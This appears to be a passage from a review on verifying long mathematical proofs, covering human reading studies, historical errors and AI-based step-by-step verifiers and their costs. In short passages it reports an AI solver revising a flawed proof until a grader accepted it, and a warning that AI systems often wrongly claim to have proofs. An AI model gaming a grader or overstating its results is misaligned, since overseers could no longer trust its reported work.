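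David Hume drew a harsher conclusion in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people make mistakes in applying them, so we should be less than certain of the result of a long calculation. By the same pⁿ formula as before, someone who makes one error per 1,000 steps will complete a 100-step calculation without mistakes about 90% of the time. Hume added that we may also misjudge our own reliability, and then misjudge how good that judgement is, and that these repeated doubts should reduce our confidence to nothing. This second argument is weaker, because we can underestimate our reliability as well as overestimate it.

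Rereading restores much of the lost confidence. Suppose each rereading catches 80% of mistakes and raises no false alarms. If the 100-step calculation passes a second reading, the chance that it is right rises from 90% to about 98%, and passing a third raises it to 99.6%. But this holds only if the readings are independent. Someone who has forgotten a condition from line 3 may forget it every time, in which case the third reading adds nothing.

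In 1993, the philosopher Tyler Burge defended the use of memory in long proofs. He argued that memory, when it works properly, preserves a result along with its original justification, so someone at line 40 who uses a result they remember from line 3 doesn't add a premise such as "I remember proving line 3". Burge's argument is about what justifies a belief, not how often memory fails, but it helps describe one kind of failure, in which a reader remembers a statement without its justification. This happens when a reader of the x² = 3x chain remembers "x = 3" but forgets the assumption x ≠ 0.

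A reader with the proof on paper can look back, but has to realise that there is something to look for. Selden and Selden (2000), in *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, give the example of a passage that begins "Let x be a number" to prove something about every number. The reader should check that x hasn't already appeared with another meaning. They suggest that readers may make such checks outside their main focus of attention. If so, the checks would be easy to skip without noticing.

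### Students and mathematicians reading short proofs

In a later experiment, the same two researchers gave eight undergraduates four arguments that earlier students had written to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The researchers considered only one a proof. At first, 46% of the students' verdicts were right, 25% were wrong and the rest were "unsure". After the students had reread the arguments and discussed them with an interviewer, 81% were right. The students mostly noticed faults in notation and algebra, and seldom faults in structure. For example, only two students at first rejected an argument that goes straight from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3 to n = 3m, which is what had to be proved.

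Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave the same arguments to eight mathematicians, followed by up to four harder ones in number theory. Seven worked out an argument's structure and assumptions before checking its lines. One noticed that an argument started with the case where n² is odd, and looked ahead to check that it also covered the even case. All of them rejected the argument that assumes its conclusion.

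The line checks were less formal than one might expect. Between them, the mathematicians read 225 assertions that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 only after some thought:

| Reason for accepting the assertion | Times |
|---|---|
| Wrote or described a small proof of it | 15 |
| Gave an informal argument for it | 33 |
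| Tried examples | 19 |
| Other reasons | 10 |

In two of the 19 cases, one example was enough to convince the checker. One mathematician tried only a = 2 before accepting that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. The claim is true, but one example doesn't prove it.

Another mathematician tried n = 8 to test a formula in an argument that had already assumed that n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The number 8 leaves remainder 0, so this expert had lost track of a premise from only two lines earlier. The mistake did no harm, because the formula holds for every whole number that isn't a perfect square. But if the formula had needed the assumption, a failed test could have led the mathematician to reject a correct line.

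### Where readers look

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six arguments. The first four came from the earlier student experiment.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd and even cases, with several mistakes | 0 | 9 |
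| 2. Proof by contradiction, with two cases | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Key step left unexplained | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Assumes its conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Finds the integral of 1/x from a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Relies on a false claim about primes | 0 | 8 |

The mathematicians unanimously rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates accepted them about half the time. But readers could spot most of the mistakes with little or no context from far back in the argument. The sixth argument, for example, includes the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. A reader can refute this with the number 9, whose only prime factor is 3, without looking at any other line.

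Mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for undergraduates. Most of the extra movements were between one line and the next. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many longer jumps they made. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out unstated reasons why one line followed from another. To test this, they counted how often each reader of the sixth argument went from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians did this more than undergraduates, especially where the later line needed a reason.

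This may not mean that experts check proofs locally, because the sixth argument has only nine lines, and Inglis and Alcock chose it partly for its length. A reader can easily remember a definition from six lines earlier and use it without looking back. Inglis and Alcock also searched only for connections between neighbouring lines, and they acknowledge that many proofs require combining several earlier lines.

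The eye-movement study also casts doubt on what mathematicians say about their own reading. Several of Weber's participants said they first skimmed a whole proof for an overview. But mathematicians in the eye-movement study spent, on average, half their reading time before first looking at the last line, which is too late for a quick first pass. One said afterwards that she normally scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed otherwise. The two studies are compatible if readers work out the structure as they go, for example by noticing a case assumption when they reach it.

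Short proofs may give readers little reason to skim. For *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) therefore recorded mathematicians' eye movements as they read entire research papers and the proofs inside them, and again found no evidence of skimming. This makes it less likely that experts begin a long argument by looking for how its distant parts connect, but we can't tell from eye movements alone whether they miss errors.

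### Disagreement about what a proof may assume

The mathematicians in the eye-movement study split almost evenly on three of the six arguments. One rejected the second argument because it put the parts in the wrong order and didn't explain them. The fifth argument uses properties of the number e and of logarithms, and one mathematician couldn't tell which definitions it started from. Some textbooks define the logarithm first and use it to define the exponential function, and others do the reverse, so whether a step is circular can depend on which definitions the argument uses.

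Weber's participants had similar trouble with the argument that goes straight from n · n = 3x to "n is a multiple of 3". The step follows from a standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. All eight saw this, but they didn't know whether students on the course were allowed to use the theorem. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one wouldn't decide. They disagreed about which statements belonged in Γ, which they couldn't have settled by rereading the argument.

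These samples were small, but Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, also found substantial disagreement when they asked 109 mathematicians about a single calculus argument. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. However, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found strong agreement among 94 mathematicians that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they considered unusual. Because experts disagree about some proofs, anyone who uses their verdicts as labels should first tell them which results and definitions they may take for granted.

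### What happens over longer distances

There is little direct evidence on how well people check long proofs, and none of the work above shows whether mathematicians miss more errors when a premise is further from the step that uses it. Neither Weber nor Inglis and Alcock varied the length of a proof, or the distance between a premise and its use, while keeping the mathematics the same. Weber's participants spent at most 20 minutes on a proof, whereas checking a research proof can take weeks.

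Experiments with ordinary text come closer to testing distance. Albrecht and O'Brien reported in 1993 that people read a sentence more slowly if it conflicted with something several sentences earlier. In one story, a woman described as a strict vegetarian later orders a cheeseburger. Readers can evidently notice such a conflict even when the sentences in between aren't about her diet. But slower reading doesn't show that they would report an error, and a vegetarian's diet is much easier to remember than whether a definition used < or ≤.

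Code reviewers face a similar problem, since a line may depend on a declaration hundreds of lines away. A study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by a company that sells review software, found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line when a change was longer than a few hundred lines. Reviewers may have grown tired or lost track, but the longer changes may also have had fewer defects per line, or reviewers may have gone through them faster. The study doesn't isolate the effect of distance from a premise any better than the AI benchmarks do.

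### Kempe's short proof and Hales's long one

Expert mathematicians have sometimes missed an error in a proof for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890.

Kempe's method was to remove one country from the map, colour the rest, and put the country back. In the hardest case, the country has five neighbours that together use all four colours, with blue appearing twice. Kempe wanted to recolour both blue neighbours so that the country itself could be blue. He made two changes:

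1. Swap blue and yellow in the part of the map connected to the first blue neighbour. A chain of red and green countries keeps this change from reaching the yellow neighbour.
2. Swap blue and green in the part connected to the second blue neighbour. A chain of red and yellow countries keeps this change from reaching the green neighbour.

Either change works on its own. But the first turns some yellow countries blue, and these may include countries in the red and yellow chain. If they do, the chain no longer limits how far the second change spreads. Kempe relied on a fact about the original colouring after he had changed the colouring.

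A verifier can miss this kind of error by failing to ask whether a premise still holds. But Kempe's case is poor evidence that length makes errors hard to spot, because his proof took only a few pages and the two changes were close together. The proof was accepted for eleven years, but that doesn't mean people checked it carefully. One of Weber's participants said that he doesn't read the proofs in research papers if he is already convinced of the result. Many people who believed Kempe may have done the same.

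In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. A journal assigned twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005, and Hales led a project that completed a formal version in 2014.

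The referees ran out of time and energy, but as far as anyone knows, they didn't miss a serious error. They had too many things to check, and would have even if every calculation had listed its premises beside it. Kempe's readers had very little to check and still missed a premise that had stopped being true. These are separate problems, so they shouldn't both be described as failures to follow a long argument.

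### How mathematicians checked the unit distance result

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this maximum grows only barely faster than n. The model showed that for infinitely many n, the maximum is at least n raised to some fixed power greater than 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter proof and their reflections on the result the same month in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

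The nine mathematicians who signed the paper may not all have checked the complete solution. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers writes that he doesn't have the background for a detailed assessment. The paper doesn't include the total checking time or the number of people who went through every line.

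The group also made the argument easier to check. The original proof needed a sequence of ever larger number systems in which many primes split into factors in a controlled way. After reading it, Will Sawin suggested using a single prime, which removed much of the bookkeeping. The revised proof can be explained in a few pages to a reader who knows some graduate-level number theory. Victor Wang writes that this made checking fairly smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer version in detail.

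Even in this short proof, a reader has to remember that a whole number k used in the construction must stay fixed while the number systems grow without limit. The proof calculates k from a fixed list of seven primes, so k doesn't depend on the size of the system. If k had to grow too, the power of n that the proof guarantees would fall towards 1, and the disproof would fail. The published example guarantees a power of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The need to keep k fixed resembles the earlier example in which a writer fixes N and later needs it to exceed x.

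Neither a correct rewrite nor a formal proof shows that the original steps were sound, but Thomas Bloom writes that the original AI proof was completely valid. The model generated the mathematics in that proof in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's original working, which some of the mathematicians also read, was longer and contained many abandoned ideas. An overseer who wants to judge how the model reasoned would have to check that working.

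*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later formal proof in Lean, which has 14,831 lines and assumes two earlier results without proving them. The human readers relied on published work for the same two results, so neither the Lean proof nor the human check covers everything down to the axioms.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another member of the group, warns that this success doesn't reflect all the times an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Weber's interviews suggest one reason. Four of his eight participants said they were more inclined to assume that an odd step was wrong if a student had written it than if a mathematician had. Readers may give a model's polished proof the benefit of the doubt they normally give a colleague's, whether or not that is warranted.

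### Showing people a step's premises

Software could help checkers find earlier lines. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe ReasonDiag, an interface they built for inspecting a model's reasoning. They first surveyed nine experienced users. Four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or changed direction, and one said the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier".

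ReasonDiag treats each sentence as a step. A language model then lists the premises of each step that contains a checkable claim, using the aggregative method from PARC. A search tool looks for evidence about factual claims, and the program Z3 tests whether steps follow from their premises. The user gets three linked views:

- An overview shows the steps along a line, with red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps it affects.
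- A section view groups the steps under short summaries. Clicking on a suspected logical error shows its premises, and a red outline marks any step that depends on an earlier error, even if the step itself looks correct.
- The original text scrolls to whichever step the user selects.

The red outline shows inherited errors separately, so a user can trace a suspicious answer back to its source. One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, did this with a 97-step calculation. She followed the red links from the final answer to a subtraction where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands digit but hadn't reduced that digit.

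In another case, the model gave some baseball statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated the figures without that caveat and eventually treated them as established. A participant found this by following the links forward. Dropping the caveat is the same kind of error as using "x = 3" without the case assumption it depends on.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. They gave lower scores to how clearly it showed premises (5.81) and the spread of errors (5.44). Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps people more than plain text does, but they don't report a comparison group that read plain text. The ratings show that people liked the tool, but not how many more errors they found with it or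 whether they found them faster.

The automatic checks also make many mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 reasoning chains with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because a user can dismiss one by reading a few premises, while a missed error could mean searching the whole chain. That is reasonable if the user examines every flag carefully, but after several false alarms in a row, some people might start to dismiss flags too quickly.

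The display also becomes hard to read when one step affects many others. One participant said that with enough crossing lines, it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". An early definition that the whole argument relies on would produce the most lines.

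## Whether selected premises beat the full text

Giving the verifier only the premises selected for a step saves it from reading irrelevant lines, but the selection can leave out a line that the step needs. A verifier with the whole argument can still look for that line. So the value of selection depends on how often it leaves out something necessary and how much harm the extra text would have done.

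### The arithmetic of missed premises

Suppose a selector finds each premise with probability 0.9, about GPT-4o's rate in the PARC tests, and that its misses are independent. It then finds all the premises for a three-premise step 0.9³ = 73% of the time. For an argument with fifty steps that need two premises each, it has to find a premise a hundred times, and it succeeds every time in only about 0.003% of cases. If it finds each premise with probability 0.99, that figure rises to 37%.

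Leaving out a needed premise usually causes a false alarm, because the step no longer follows from what the verifier has. It can also hide an error, for example if the verifier never receives the writer's definition of "increasing" and uses a stricter one.

An extra premise usually does less harm than a missing one. A statement that follows from Γ still follows when we add another line to Γ, so extra lines give a perfect reasoner no grounds for rejecting a sound step. Irrelevant lines do distract real verifiers, but one among five has only a small effect. It therefore makes sense to include doubtful lines. If doing so raises the chance of finding each premise from 0.9 to 0.99, the verifier will have all the premises for a three-premise step 97% of the time.

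A selector can include irrelevant statements, but it must exclude any whose scope has ended. For example, if it supplies "x = 3" after the case that assumed it has closed, the checker may accept a bad step.

### How often people and models leave premises out

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, measured how often people cite inadequate premises for a reasoning step. They used P-FOLIO, a dataset in which annotators solved short logic problems step by step and cited the premises of each step. A language model translated the steps into logical formulas, and the program Z3 tested whether each one followed from its cited premises. Of the 1,305 steps tested, 230 failed. With all of the problem's premises, 191 of those 230 passed, so the citations were inadequate for about 15% of steps.

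In one case, the step's conclusion is that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The annotator cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but not the premise that he was a German politician. The problem has only these two premises, so the annotator can hardly have lost track of the second, and probably left it out because it seemed obvious, as people tend to do.

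Only 21 of the 230 failures turned out to be human reasoning errors, so treating a failed check as a sign of bad reasoning would have been wrong more than 90% of the time.

Real misses also aren't independent. A selector that misses a definition in line 3 will probably miss it for every later step that uses it. In the P-FOLIO data, 78% of the translated steps passed. If the failures had fallen at random among derivations of equal length, about 42% of derivations would have had no failures, but 55% had none. Differences in length explain some of that gap, and clustering of failures within derivations probably explains the rest.

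*Prove What You Can* (2026) found a similar pattern when models listed the supports for their steps and a theorem prover checked them. The prover rejected 2.8% of the simplest steps ("if A then B, and A, so B") but 21.5% of compound steps, which combine several inferences. In a quarter of the rejected compound steps, the model mentioned a support in its reasoning but did not list it, compared with 4% of the accepted ones.

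The fifty-step calculation is too pessimistic because missed premises cluster in fewer arguments. But they cluster in the complicated steps, where a verifier most needs the right premises.

One remedy is to recheck every failed step against the full text, as Ansari and Liza did. This adds only 18% more checks in their data. Rechecking is safe for their problems, whose premises hold throughout, but the full text of a proof with cases includes assumptions that no longer apply. It also misses bad steps that passed because a definition was missing, since it covers only failed steps.

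### Sun's test on 21 research-level proofs

Sun's June 2026 study tested step-by-step checking on much harder material. The verifier, an agent built on GPT-5.4, writes a separate file for each step. Each file contains the three lists from Sun's notation: statements from the proof that are still in force, outside theorems, and background rules. For each outside theorem, the agent must write down the exact statement it uses, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why the theorem applies.

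Every step starts as open. The agent marks it verified once it has written out a complete derivation and confirmed each outside theorem. It marks a step flawed only if it can name a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. A second pass checks the fault and reopens the step if the complaint is only about wording or a standard convention. The agent accepts the proof when every step is verified, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or after five rounds in a row without progress.

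The test used AI-written proofs for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose questions from their own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs sound and 10 flawed. To get credit for a flawed proof, a pipeline also had to locate a faulty step. Sun ran four pipelines three times each, and these are the averages:

| Pipeline | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
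|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Structured agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The structured agent was the only pipeline that accepted no flawed proof, but it rejected three sound ones. Overall it did no better than plain sentence-by-sentence checking, which used nearly the same instructions but without the three lists. The two differ by one proof in each column. Both beat the whole-proof prompts by two or three proofs, which is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

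Ten flawed proofs are also too few to show that false acceptances are rare. A verifier that accepts a quarter of flawed proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. In a separate test, Sun ran the agent ten times on a shortened version of one flawed proof, and it accepted the proof once. Some of the nine rejections were poorly justified. The agent rejected the proof because a claim contradicted earlier statements, but the claim was part of a proof by contradiction, where such a conflict is expected.

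Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a single prompt to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, got all 21 right. Sun suspects that Google may have tuned the model, directly or indirectly, on First Proof material from the internet. That is plausible, since the problems and the expert comments are public. Gemini may also be better at this task, and the study's results fit both explanations. If it is better, a good model with a simple prompt doesn't need the structure.

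Working alone, Sun chose the proofs and wrote the prompts for all the pipelines. Other people provided the expert labels, which limits the room for bias. Sun also discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned First Proof.

The study is weaker evidence about selected premises than it may seem, because none of the four methods it compared strictly limited the check to those premises. The structured agent and the sentence-by-sentence pipeline both begin by reading the complete proof, and neither hides any of it later, so the comparison is between ways of organising notes on a proof.

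### Premises that appear nowhere in the text

The three sound proofs that the agent rejected all relied on something not stated in the text. One is about lattices in semisimple Lie groups, which are certain groups of continuous symmetries. Specialists on this kind of problem assume these groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition doesn't require it. The agent wouldn't add the assumption itself, so it couldn't finish the check. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent verified the proof.

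The other two proofs involve a kernel, a table of numbers that records how similar each pair of data points is. Both proofs divide by the table's diagonal entries. People who work with kernels take these entries to be positive, but the problem only requires the table to be positive semidefinite. This condition allows zeros on the diagonal, as in a two-by-two table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

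Neither selecting premises nor rereading the full text can help here. Sun's paper is inconsistent about how the whole-proof prompts handled the Lie group proof. One passage says they overlooked the gap, and another says they rejected the proof. Whether a rejection counts as a mistake depends on the intended reader. Weber's mathematicians similarly disagreed about which theorems a student could use. The simplest remedy is to list the field's conventions along with the problem. Sun suggests letting the agent ask an expert.

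A verifier could also supply the missing premise itself, as Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT does. But it might supply one that the problem doesn't justify, such as x ≠ 0 in the x² = 3x chain.

Models that read a full solution seem to fill gaps without being asked. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave model judges worked solutions with a required computation deleted and asked whether the answer followed. The judges said it did for 78% to 99% of the solutions, depending on the model. Accepting such a solution is defensible if the reader can work out the deleted step from the rest. But the tolerance that lets a verifier accept an unstated convention could also lead it to overlook a missing case.

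### Rewriting a proof into self-contained blocks

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* restricts the context given to the verifier. A model rewrites the proof into blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A block can also inherit assumptions from the proposition or theorem that contains it. To check a block, the verifier receives the block, its inherited assumptions and the statements of the results the block uses. A final model call checks the reported errors against the original solution to determine which are real.

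In one example, an early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier caught the change with the proposition right beside the lemma's proof.

The method did better than whole-proof judging on all three of its benchmarks, though the margins vary:

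- On *Hard2Verify*, after eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps. The block method flagged 28% fewer good ones.
- On research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the block method found more of the known errors, but both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.
- On 16 proofs from a second batch of First Proof problems, the block method found 66% of the errors that referees had identified, compared with 54% for whole-proof judging, with about the same precision. Since there were only 24 errors, the difference is about three.

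The paper also tested the method with parts removed. The verifier did much worse when given each original step with only the problem statement than when given the step with the whole solution. Part of this gap is due to the labels, because *Hard2Verify* counts inherited errors as wrong and a verifier given only one step can't detect them. But even with the whole solution, checking each step separately took about 56 calls to find as many wrong steps as whole-proof judging found in one.

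Two other results complicate the case for short contexts. Judging the entire rewritten proof in a single call beat ordinary whole-proof judging, so some of the benefit comes from clearer writing. When the block verdicts were binding on the final call, the method did worse than ordinary whole-proof judging, so the best result for restricted checks depended on a model that read everything at the end.

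Another reason to hide the surrounding text is unrelated to length. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a solver that revised its proof in response to a grader's objections until the grader accepted a deeply flawed version. The revisions probably removed only the faults the grader could see. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, the remedy was to extract the lemmas and check them in a fresh context.

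### One segment at a time, with the full proof in view

A verifier can focus on one part of a proof and still see the rest. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the verifier the problem, the complete solution and one segment, and instruct it to check only that segment. This avoids the risk of a selector dropping a premise, but the verifier still has to find the relevant lines itself, and its input is no shorter than the full text.

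The approach is called pessimistic because a single reported error is enough to reject the proof. The simple version checks the whole proof several times. The progressive version checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks. The results below, for two models, give balanced F1 for whole proofs, not single steps.

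| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One whole-proof check | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve whole-proof checks | 0.87 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One whole-proof check | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve whole-proof checks | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, three rounds | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

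Progressive checking takes two to four times as much compute as a single check and gives most or all of the benefit of twelve single checks. On a sample of 300 olympiad solutions, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of the rejected proofs that annotators had labelled sound, and concluded that 10 contained critical errors the annotators had missed. For the smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense.

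Mahdavi and colleagues, discussed earlier, got the opposite result. Converted to balanced F1, their figures are about 0.85 for whole-proof judging and 0.53 for step-by-step judging, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. Their whole-proof judge already caught about 92% of flawed proofs, so extra checks could catch few more flawed proofs but could wrongly reject many sound ones. They also judged every step separately, while progressive checking stops at much larger segments and uses a prompt that tells the model not to penalize minor, easily fixed faults.

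Pessimistic checking also helped a model write proofs. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 when it answered directly, 17 when twelve whole-proof checks guided its revisions, and 22 with progressive checking. Progressive checking used about 985,000 tokens, compared with 1.3 million for the twelve whole-proof checks and 129,000 for answering directly. The scores come from one attempt at six problems, so they are only a rough guide.

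### How the cost grows with length

The methods differ more in cost as arguments get longer. Suppose each step is 100 tokens long and needs three premises. The verifier, together with the selector if there is one, then has to read roughly this many tokens:

| Method | 40 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, once | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Progressive, three rounds | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| Every step with the full proof in view | 164,000 | 16 million |
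| Model selects premises, then checks each step | 98,000 | 8.2 million |
| Writer cites premises, verifier checks each step | 16,000 | 160,000 |

Selecting premises after the argument is written saves only about half the reading, because the selector reads the argument so far at every step. If the writer cites the premises instead, the reading grows only in proportion to the argument's length. The same is true of progressive checking, but its smallest segments in a 400-step proof would be 100 steps long.

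These figures exclude the models' output. Huang and colleagues treat one output token from GPT-5-mini as costing the same as eight input tokens, so a method that makes many short calls can still be expensive if the model reasons at length in each. The block method makes about 22 calls per run on *Hard2Verify*, including one per block to check that the rewriting was faithful, while whole-proof judging makes one. The block method therefore uses much more computation when the two are compared at equal numbers of runs. On the First Proof problems, though, additional runs of whole-proof judging found hardly any more errors, so computation alone doesn't seem to explain the block method's lead there.
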